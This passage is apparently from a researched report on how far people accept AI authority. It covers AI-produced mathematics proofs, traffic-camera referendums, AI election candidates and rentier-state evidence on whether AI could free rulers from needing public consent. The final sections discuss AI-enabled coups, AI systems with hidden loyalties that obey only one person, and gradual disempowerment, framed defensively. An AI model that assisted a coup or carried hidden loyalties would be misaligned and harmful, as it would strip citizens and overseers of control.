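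The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. That acceptance has usually depended on other mathematicians working through the proof and understanding it. Alpöge admitted presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

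On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-produced answers could stop mathematicians from passing ideas on to each other.

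In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) explains why an answer might be worth little by itself. People who don't understand a subject tend to ask the wrong questions about it, so a correct answer may not help them. They also can't gain deep understanding just by reading someone else's solution. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. Other mathematicians have not been able to follow it fully, so even if it is valid, it has had less impact than one would hope.

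Cohn's argument is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and everyone can now rely on those conclusions even if no one understands the proof. It is stronger for problems that mattered mainly for the ideas people expected to find while solving them.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish, including any part that AI produced.

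In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced with an internal model and has since retracted some because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. The papers named no human authors. David Resnik, a bioethicist, argues that people can't take moral responsibility for something they don't understand, as Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে* reports. Another bioethicist, Brian Earp, suggests that each AI-written paper could have a human "certifying author" who verifies the results. That person could answer for the paper without claiming to have discovered anything.

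Mathematicians seem most worried about AI's effect on training. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, which doesn't work if students can get the answers from an AI. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a once-motivated student who no longer feels like making any effort because the models can do everything. Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, says that the rush to publish is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, reports that Tao and others want more human-centred training and stronger oral examinations. These are only anecdotes, and nobody yet knows how many students will give up.

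### What the experts gave up

| Function | Hurricane forecasting | Breast screening | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | Mostly left to models, which specialists combine | Shared; AI replaced most second readings in the trial | Lost to AI on several famous problems |
| Certifying it | Specialists approve the forecast; the storm later tests it | Radiologists decide whom to recall; further tests confirm | Software checks the steps of formal proofs; people check the statement |
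| Answering for it | The Center | Radiologists and the screening service | Human authors, if journals follow the Leiden Declaration |
| Training successors | Little dispute so far | Trainees may get less practice if AI does more of the reading | Strongly defended |

Experts handed over the most to AI where someone could check the answer independently. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, and mathematicians can run a proof through several checkers. In all three fields, people kept, or tried to keep, responsibility for the result. This fits the experiments in which people cared a lot about whether a human made the final decision.

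### Are they protecting their status?

Professionals have an interest in arguing that AI can't replace them. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* asked whether the medallists were "talking their own book out of fear". Revue21's *Maths et IA* saw some wounded pride in mathematicians' anxiety, but also other reasons for it.

Mathematicians protested more than forecasters did, which gives some support to the suspicion that experts defend whatever gives them prestige. A forecaster whom a model beats still issues the forecast and appears on television, whereas mathematicians have won fame largely by being the first to prove something. But we would also expect mathematicians to protest more if they sincerely cared about understanding, because a proof that nobody understands lacks much of what they want from it, while a town can use a forecast without knowing why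 it is right.

Critics also point out that the profession hasn't lived up to its stated values. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced. Pachter's *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) disputes the medallists' claim that the profession nurtures its students with great care. Its examples include Julia Robinson, whom Berkeley's mathematics department barred from teaching mathematics for 35 years. These criticisms show that mathematicians often neglected understanding and students, but they don't show that either is unimportant.

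Other evidence suggests that status can't be the whole explanation. The 25 medallists already hold the highest honour in their field, although AI could make their achievements look less impressive. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and was glad of her solution because it opened up work for others. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign the declaration, even though his research group lost one of its main motivations when AI learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's help. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he replies that many mathematicians, himself included, don't put understanding first, and that some see it mainly as a means of solving problems.

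In the Quinnipiac poll, 95% of Americans wanted a human to help read their scans. Patients have no professional status to protect, so radiologists who want the same thing are not just acting in their own interest.

We will learn more about mathematicians' motives when AI gets better at explaining its proofs. Cohn complains that current models often produce correct but messy and poorly motivated solutions. If a future model wrote proofs that students could learn from, mathematicians who care about understanding should welcome them, though they would still have good reason to worry about how new mathematicians are trained. If they still gave the AI no credit for its discoveries, concern for status would become a more likely explanation for their resistance.

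Judges may come to defend their work in a similar way, by pointing out that later courts learn the law from the reasons judges write. That argument would fail if an AI wrote better reasons. Judges could still object that nobody had given the AI the right to decide, an objection mathematicians can't make about a proof.

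## Votes on traffic cameras and AI candidates

Voters have rarely had a direct say on whether a machine should have authority over them. But American towns have voted since 1991 on whether cameras may do part of a police officer's job, and candidates in a few countries have promised to let an AI make their decisions if elected. Unlike survey answers, these votes could change whether a person or a machine makes the decisions.

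A traffic camera has only narrow authority. A sensor detects a car that runs a red light or exceeds a set speed, the camera photographs the number plate, and a fine arrives by post. A police officer at the same junction could let the driver off with a warning.

### Forty-six local votes and one statewide

The first vote was in Peoria, Arizona, in March 1991, when almost 70% of voters opposed speed cameras. *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* is the fullest record and covers 46 local votes up to November 2025. Voters rejected cameras in 42. The list gives a total of 1,257,997 voters in twelve states, although its table includes towns in fifteen.

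TheNewspaper.com, which keeps the list, opposes cameras, but its figures seem to be accurate. Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement* gives county election results for three of the 2010 votes. Both sources put the share against cameras in Houston at 52.8%, and their figures for Anaheim, California, and Mukilteo, Washington, differ by less than a percentage point. The site could have missed votes that cameras won, but it would have to have missed 38 for wins and losses to be equal, which seems very unlikely.

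Arizona voters then approved Proposition 319 statewide on 3 November 2026, with 61% in favor, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras in cities*. Cities without a camera contract by the end of the year can't introduce cameras. Cities that already use them, such as Phoenix and Mesa, must hold a local vote on whether to continue, and another every ten years. Republican legislators put the measure on the ballot, but KNAU's *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* (2026) reported that the same voters gave Democrats control of both houses of the legislature. Many people who voted for Democrats must therefore have voted against cameras.

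The ten-year renewals resemble the revocable mandate that would strengthen an AI's claim to set taxes. But the measure gives voters much more power to remove cameras than to introduce them. A small town that grows into a city will not be able to install cameras, even if most residents want them, unless the state's voters change the law.

### Money, appeals and the officer's judgement

Vote results don't show why people voted as they did, so the best evidence comes from campaigners. The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026), the text of Proposition 319, lists three aims: to keep enforcement with trained officers, to protect people from private companies that enforce the law for profit, and to stop governments from using enforcement to raise money. Supporters quoted in the official voter pamphlet, the Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 319* (2026), also complained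 of surveillance and a lack of due process.

The complaint about money had some basis. Autoblog reported in 2014 that the company running the cameras in Nassau County, New York, kept 38% of the revenue, so it earned more when drivers broke the law more often. Chicago had shortened its yellow lights from 3 seconds to 2.9, which brought in another $7.7 million in fines. Prosecutors had charged the former head of the city's camera supplier with bribing officials, and she later pleaded guilty. The campaigns tried to persuade voters that somebody profited from the cameras, and the stealth-democracy theory predicts that this belief would reduce support for them.

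Cleveland's campaigners concentrated on appeals, arguing that the camera programme was illegal because the city, rather than a court, oversaw them (Insurance Journal, 2014). The city also received the fines, which had come to more than $5 million that year, so drivers who appealed had to persuade the body that would lose money if they succeeded.

Officials could fix all of these problems and keep the cameras by paying the supplier a flat fee, giving the fines to a road safety fund and letting a court hear appeals. The objection that officers use judgement is different, because it concerns the machine itself. According to KJZZ's *Voters pass Prop. 319, banning photo traffic enforcement in Arizona, AP says* (2026), supporters of the ban noted that officers are sometimes lenient with drivers a little over the limit, while a camera system tickets everyone above a set speed. Weber would have counted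 this equal treatment as an advantage, but many drivers seem to prefer an official who might let them off.

In the Arizona Secretary of State's pamphlet, opponents of the ban replied that a trained officer already checks the photographs before issuing a ticket. In the experiments on courts, even a brief human review made an algorithm's decisions seem about as fair as a judge's. Voters still approved the camera ban, perhaps because few of them knew about the officer's review. Or they may have wanted an officer who had seen them drive and might listen to an explanation, rather than one who approves photographs in an office.

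Cleveland's measure allowed the city to enforce camera violations only if a police officer wrote the ticket, and the city said that stationing officers at the cameras would cost too much. About 77.5% of voters supported the measure, and according to Autoblog, a majority in each of the 332 precincts voted against the cameras. About half of Cleveland's residents were Black, so the result is hard to reconcile with Miller and Keiser's experiment, in which Black respondents tended to prefer a camera to a white officer. But the experiment offered a choice between a camera and an officer, while people in Cleveland could expect many junctions to have neither.

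### Who puts cameras on the ballot

The 46 votes are not a fair sample of American opinion, because towns where people like their cameras have little reason to vote on them. Most of the places that voted had opponents who were angry and organised enough to force a vote. According to Autoblog's article, there were 495 red-light camera programmes in late 2014, but the list contains only 35 votes up to then.

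| Vote | Against cameras | Who put it on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, 2014 | 77.5% | Opponents |
| Tucson, Arizona, 2015 | 65.9% | Volunteers, with 53,000 signatures |
| Garfield Heights, Ohio, 2024 | 56% | City officials who wanted cameras |
| South Euclid, Ohio, 2025 | 58.1% | City officials who wanted cameras |
| Arizona, 2026 | 61% | Republican state legislators |

*Tucson, Arizona Voters Reject Traffic Cameras* describes the signature campaign in that city. Axios' *Capitol Roundup* (2026) explained that Arizona legislators who opposed cameras wanted to go straight to the voters because the governor might veto a ban. Opponents sought this vote too, but it covered the whole state, including places where nobody had campaigned against cameras before. The statewide vote is therefore better evidence of general opinion than any of the local votes.

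The two Ohio suburbs are weaker exceptions to the selection problem than they seem, because officials were asking towns already known to dislike cameras. Garfield Heights had voted against them in 2010 and 2011, and South Euclid in 2011. The National Motorists Association's *Ohio Voters Reject Speed Cameras* reports that officials in Garfield Heights expected residents to relax the city's ban. Opposition was slightly higher in the new votes in both places. This doesn't refute the theory that people get used to machines, because the bans had given residents little chance to get used to the cameras.

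Opponents had also forced Michigan's vote on emergency managers, so it had a similar bias.

### Polls, and cameras in Sweden

Cameras have done much better in opinion polls. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, surveyed drivers in 14 large American cities with red-light cameras, and about two-thirds supported them. The more recent Rutgers research also found majority support.

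Selection explains part of the gap between polls and votes, because the cities in the 2011 survey had kept their cameras for years. Opposition to speed cameras in particular can't explain much of the gap, because voters also rejected red-light cameras in 14 of the 16 votes that concerned only them.

Campaigns probably explain more. A person answering a poll may picture a reckless driver getting a fine. By election day, she has heard about short yellow lights and the company's share of the money, and may have remembered her own ticket. Drivers know when a camera has cost them $100 but not when one has saved them from a crash, so people who have had a ticket are more likely to campaign than people whose lives the cameras have saved.

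Sweden has more than 2,000 speed cameras, and surveys have generally found that most Swedes approve of them. Signs warn drivers before they reach a camera, the fines go to the national government rather than the local council, and the police have to identify the driver from the photograph before they can fine anyone. These rules deal with several of the American complaints. But Swedes also trust their government more than Americans do, and they have not voted on their cameras, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the rules. Other European countries have extended automated enforcement to offences such as tailgating and not wearing a seat belt, as Ross noted in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2014.

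### Whether voters rejected something that worked

If cameras save lives, people in these votes rejected a machine that does a job well, but otherwise they may simply have rejected a bad policy.

Supporters of the cameras have some good evidence. According to the Arizona pamphlet, police in Phoenix found 31% fewer red-light crashes at the junctions with cameras. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied 14 cities that had switched their cameras off and found about 30% more fatal red-light crashes than it would have expected with the cameras still on.

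The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2020 study of Houston, which removed its cameras after the 2010 vote. Using twelve years of police records, they found that the cameras had changed the kinds of accident people had, but found no evidence of fewer accidents or injuries overall. Drivers who brake hard to avoid a fine are less likely to hit a car crossing their path and more likely to be hit from behind. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since fatal crashes are a small share of all accidents and Houston is only one city.

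The Arizona Daily Star's *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras* reported that traffic deaths in Tucson had risen by 80% in the decade after the city removed its cameras. But a traffic engineer in the Arizona pamphlet puts the statewide increase at 70% since 2010, so most of Tucson's increase might have happened even with the cameras. The mayor, Regina Romero, said she was "flabbergasted" that residents had voted against cameras again. The council then voted 6–1 not to seek a contract before the deadline, which ended any chance of bringing cameras back under the new law.

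Some voters may also have confused traffic cameras, which photograph offenders, with automatic number-plate readers, which record every passing car. Miranda Schubert, the only council member who wanted to continue, blamed this confusion. Proposition 319 doesn't restrict number-plate readers, so people who voted for it because they feared mass surveillance left those readers in place.

An AI benefits system would face a harder campaign than traffic cameras in one respect, because its rules would be less simple. But it might do better in another, because it could consider people's circumstances. A camera gives a driver speeding to a hospital the same ticket as anyone else, while an AI could consider her explanation.

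### Voting on being judged by a machine

In November 2020, 56% of California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on algorithmic risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. An earlier poll had found 39% in favour, 32% against and 29% undecided, so most of the undecided voters seem to have voted against it.

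Civil rights groups had argued that the scores could be racially biased. But the bail industry, which stood to lose its business, had forced the vote and led the campaign, and some voters presumably wanted to keep cash bail. The result is only weak evidence of how voters view algorithms.

On 30 November 2025, voters in the Swiss canton of Zurich rejected a popular initiative for six digital rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine, a right to live offline and a right to be forgotten (wording published by the cantonal parliament, Kantonsrat Zürich). They also rejected parliament's counter-proposal (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Some people could have voted no because they agreed with the cantonal government that existing rights gave enough protection, or because they disliked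 one of the other five rights, and still objected strongly to being judged by a machine.

### The people behind AI candidates

AI candidates have done badly almost everywhere, but in each of the four best-known cases a person would have held the office.

| Candidate | Election | Who would have held the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 votes, roughly 9%; third of three |
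| AI Steve | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 votes, about 0.3% |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 primary | Victor Miller | 327 votes, 3% |
| Gaitana IA | Colombian Congress, March 2026 | Carlos Redondo Rincón (Senate) and Luz Rincón (House) | Under 3,000 votes, less than 2% for the Indigenous seat |

Gaitana was the furthest from an AI ruler. Acosta (2026), in *‘Gaitana IA’*, says young people from a Senú Indigenous community developed it to put their traditional way of reaching agreement online. Users would propose and debate ideas, the software would organise what they said, and once they agreed on something, the two human members of Congress would decide what to do with it. Natalia Aase, one of its founders, said media reports of an AI going to Congress were wrong. Acosta takes the low vote as a sign that people are sceptical of the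 approach, but many voters may not have known what the approach was.

AI Steve worked on a similar principle. Constituents could tell a chatbot what they thought, and Endacott promised to follow their views in Parliament. A vote for either candidate was a vote for more public participation, so people who wanted an AI to rule instead of the public had no reason to choose them.

Miller's plan was closer to delegation. He promised to let VIC, a chatbot based on OpenAI's ChatGPT, make many of the city's decisions while he served as mayor. Wyoming's secretary of state insisted that the ballot carry Miller's name, not the chatbot's. OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign for breaking its rules. It could presumably have done the same to a sitting mayor, who would then have had to decide for himself or find another supplier.

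Two other minor candidates ran in the same Cheyenne primary without an AI and got 292 and 288 votes, against Miller's 327. His low result therefore looks typical for an outsider with little support in that election, and his promise to hand decisions to a chatbot doesn't seem to have helped or hurt him much.

Independents and new parties usually lose even when people like their ideas, because many voters don't want to waste their vote on someone who can't win. AI candidates also attract protest votes and votes from people who find the idea funny. In Japan, a small AI Party followed Matsuda's campaign and says it leaves all its policy-making to AI. It won a council seat in the small town of Kosaka in 2024. A human councillor holds the seat, so the result alone doesn't show whether people voted for the technology or for a neighbour.

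A referendum on giving an AI one power would be more informative. A popular mayor could ask voters to let an AI decide which roads the city repairs first, and promise to stay in office whatever the result. People could vote against the AI without voting against the mayor, and nobody would have to support an unknown candidate to vote for the AI.

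## Whether rulers would still need public consent

Houston removed its red-light cameras and England's government withdrew its exam model after people objected. Governments often give way to strong opposition, partly because they need people to work, pay tax, run offices and fight. Several writers argued in 2025 that AI could do these things instead, and that rulers would then have little reason to care whether the public accepted their rule.

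Their argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that rulers could ignore people who refuse to be governed by an AI, as a dictator with an army of robots could. The second is that nobody would ask people for their consent, because AI would replace officials through many small steps, most of them welcome. For example, a benefits agency that gradually stopped training caseworkers might never face any refusal.

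### What rulers need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the state both openly, for example by voting, and without trying, because the state can't function without them. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, even if it cared little about the people who benefited.

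The dependence argument goes like this:

1. Every government needs money, administrators and armed force.
2. At present people supply all of these, and they can hold them back. Taxpayers can stop cooperating, as Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance predicts they will if the state breaks its promises. Officials can work slowly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. Rulers make concessions to avoid this.
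4. AI could do the administration and the fighting, and taxes on AI companies could supply the money.
5. Refusal would then cost rulers much less, so they would concede less and might take back what they had already conceded.

Suppose workers pay 60% of a government's revenue, and a fifth of them stop paying in protest against AI courts. The government loses 12% of its revenue and will probably have to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies have grown so much that workers supply only 5%, the same protest costs it 1%.

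In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people either bring in taxes and profits or can threaten the power of those institutions. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies grow to the share of state revenue that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that governments are losing their reason to invest in people.

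*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. An officer who wants to arrest a parliament today needs hundreds of people, any of whom might refuse or warn the press. If he had AI systems that obeyed only him, he would need hardly anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

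Pensioners' influence suggests that force matters more than money. Retired people pay less tax than they did while working, and armies don't recruit them, but democratic governments court them because they vote. Their votes count because officials would report an election result honestly and most soldiers would refuse to keep a defeated president in office. People can apparently keep their influence after they stop being useful to the economy, as long as somebody would enforce the result of an election. AI in the police and the army would therefore threaten public consent more directly than AI in offices and factories.

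### Replacement without a decision

Governments could stop seeking public consent even without a dictator or anyone who wants to take power. Kulveit and colleagues stress that ordinary incentives would be enough. AI is cheaper than officials and applies policies more consistently. Governments also fear falling behind countries that use it, and ministers may prefer software to officials who might take bribes or build up a following. At first, crime and petty corruption could fall and services could improve. Politicians would still pass laws but would increasingly ask an AI what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means.

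Replacement by drift could leave a benefits agency with no way back:

- **2027:** an AI begins to draft decisions, and caseworkers approve them.
- **2029:** the agency stops training new caseworkers, because it has more than it needs.
- **2031:** most of the experienced staff have left, and those who remain check one draft in 50.
- **2033:** parliament lets the AI issue decisions in its own name, which by then changes very little.

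A majority could vote for every step and still dislike the result, because voters would compare each step with the year before. By 2033 they could no longer choose the agency they had in 2026, because nobody would be left who knew how to run it.

One remedy for mass unemployment caused by AI could also reduce rulers' need for public consent. The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

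Nobody has yet watched a government go through this whole process, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In the British experiment on AI in public services, people who read only about its benefits trusted the government more and felt less in control, as the argument predicts. But governments that still had a human alternative have reversed automation when the public objected. England could drop its exam model within days because teachers had already sent in their own grades, and the cities that removed cameras still had police officers. A law could deliberately preserve a human alternative by requiring people to decide, say, 5% of benefit claims from start to finish. That would maintain some caseworkers' skills and show the public how caseworkers' decisions compared with the AI's.

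*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development needs chip factories, power stations and confident investors, and a society in serious economic and political trouble might not keep supplying them. A crisis would also draw attention to changes that people had ignored while everything was going well. But this objection doesn't apply to the benefits agency, which could lose its caseworkers to existing AI without any crisis.

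### Governments that live on oil

No government has yet been able to do without its people. The closest comparison is rentier states, which get much of their revenue from selling a natural resource abroad. Oil brings in a lot of money and employs few people, so these governments can keep taxes low. If dependence on taxpayers makes rulers listen, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

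*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how its oil exports, as a share of the economy, affected the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the group of rich Western countries and how democratic the country already was. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the dependence argument, because farming needs many workers and brings the state little money directly.

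The damage was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, Ross's model predicts that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by only 0.16 points.

Low taxes explained only part of oil's estimated effect, which shrank by 17% when Ross controlled for how much revenue governments raised from ordinary taxes. Higher government spending and larger military budgets each accounted for another 6% or 7%. Much of the effect also came from the Arabian Peninsula, since it fell by about 60% when he controlled for whatever else the countries there have in common.

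The main weakness of comparing different countries is that Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a dictatorship even without oil. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, so that permanent features such as location couldn't distort the result. They collected data for 163 countries going back as far as 1800 and found no sign that more oil led to less democracy. They also plotted the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them, while in 19 the two rose together. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his paper, that the effect of oil was no longer significant when he used this kind of comparison.

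Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They argued that data from most of those two centuries couldn't show how depending on oil revenue affects governments. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil harmed democracy in the later period, even when they compared each country with its own past.

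They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's 53 histories had no control group. If patients who take a drug recover more slowly than those who don't, the drug may be doing harm even though the patients taking it are getting better. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but after 1980 countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

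Andersen and Ross have the better explanation, because the dependence argument is about who gets the oil money, and before the 1970s most of it didn't go to the government. But their estimates are sensitive to the date they choose for the change. They estimate that an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered democracy scores over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they use 1980, and by 4.7 points if they use 1984. They admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

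Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the group average. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points out of 100 above that trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy protests became more common. The exact year of a peak is hard to predict and has little to do with politics, which makes this the best evidence that a ruler who needs people's money has to listen to them. But even after the peak, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

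| Research | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | Mostly different countries, 1971–97 | Oil reduces democracy, especially in poor countries |
| Haber and Menaldo | Each country with its own past, 1800–2006 | No harm from oil |
| Andersen and Ross | The same data, with a change around 1980 | Harm only after governments took control of the profits |
| Andersen and colleagues | 36 countries before and after production peaked | More democracy once oil declines |

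Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, and Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus.

The harm also seems to fall mainly on countries that are already dictatorships. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil helped dictators survive but had no average effect on democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) studied 12 countries that had found oil. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, most of them became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This evidence gives some support to the idea that AI revenue would help existing dictators, but very little to the idea that it would turn democracies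 into dictatorships.

### Where oil and AI differ

Rulers with oil money can pay soldiers, but they still need them. Ross found that oil wealth was associated with larger military budgets but not with larger armies, and Andersen and colleagues describe rulers who spend heavily to keep the armed forces loyal. Iran's last shah had oil money and a well-equipped army. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut off much of his income, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. If machines had run the oil fields and the army, the workers could not have gone on strike and the army could not have declared itself neutral. Studying oil states may therefore lead us to underestimate what AI could do for a ruler.

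The risk of revolt also affects how oil states treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that applies the oil comparison to AI, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but these figures make that doubtful. *The Intelligence Curse* relies on research that attributes Oman's generosity to its ruler's fear of an uprising. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear and therefore the reason to be generous.

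In other ways AI would give a ruler less freedom than oil does. Foreigners buy the oil, so an oil state can let its own people stay poor without losing income. An AI company that sells mainly to businesses at home will lose income if those businesses run out of customers. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could eventually trade with each other without ordinary consumers, but that would need a very different economy from today's. A ruler would also depend on whoever supplied the AI, and a foreign supplier could cut off a president as OpenAI cut off the candidate in Cheyenne.

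### Acting while refusal still counts

Rulers will need people's cooperation at least until the AI is in place. Before then, parliament has to pay for it, engineers have to build it, and officials and officers have to accept it. Any of them can refuse. Existing institutions will therefore decide who controls the AI while they still need public support. Voters have a motive to insist on strict terms, since many distrust AI companies.

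Norway shows the difference good timing can make. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But Norway didn't build these institutions because it expected oil, and few countries have institutions as good.

*Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. An early tax would secure some money for the public, but it would also give the government an income that doesn't depend on workers, which is the original cause of the problem. A government could pay the money directly to citizens and then tax their incomes, so that it still relied on them for revenue. But it could also stop the payments, unless courts and voters were still strong enough to prevent that.

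Rules about force would deal with the problem more directly. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to prohibit AI systems from helping with a coup, and to test the systems for hidden loyalties. A military AI that refused to arrest members of parliament would provide the same protection as soldiers who refuse such orders now. It might be more reliable, because nobody could frighten or bribe it. But anyone who could secretly change its instructions could remove the refusal from every machine at once, which no general can do with an army of people. Such changes would need the consent of several bodies that don't answer to the same person, much as Genoa gave no single clan control over the choice of podestà.

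All this would be difficult to achieve because voters would have to demand it while AI was still making their lives better. Kulveit and colleagues add that anyone who holds back from using AI will lose out to competitors, and they think nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this. That seems too pessimistic about courts and benefit offices, since keeping human judges won't make a country lose a war. Their argument is more convincing about armies, which governments have strong reasons to automate as fast as their rivals do. Unfortunately, replacing soldiers would also remove their ability to refuse orders, which protects everyone else's vote.
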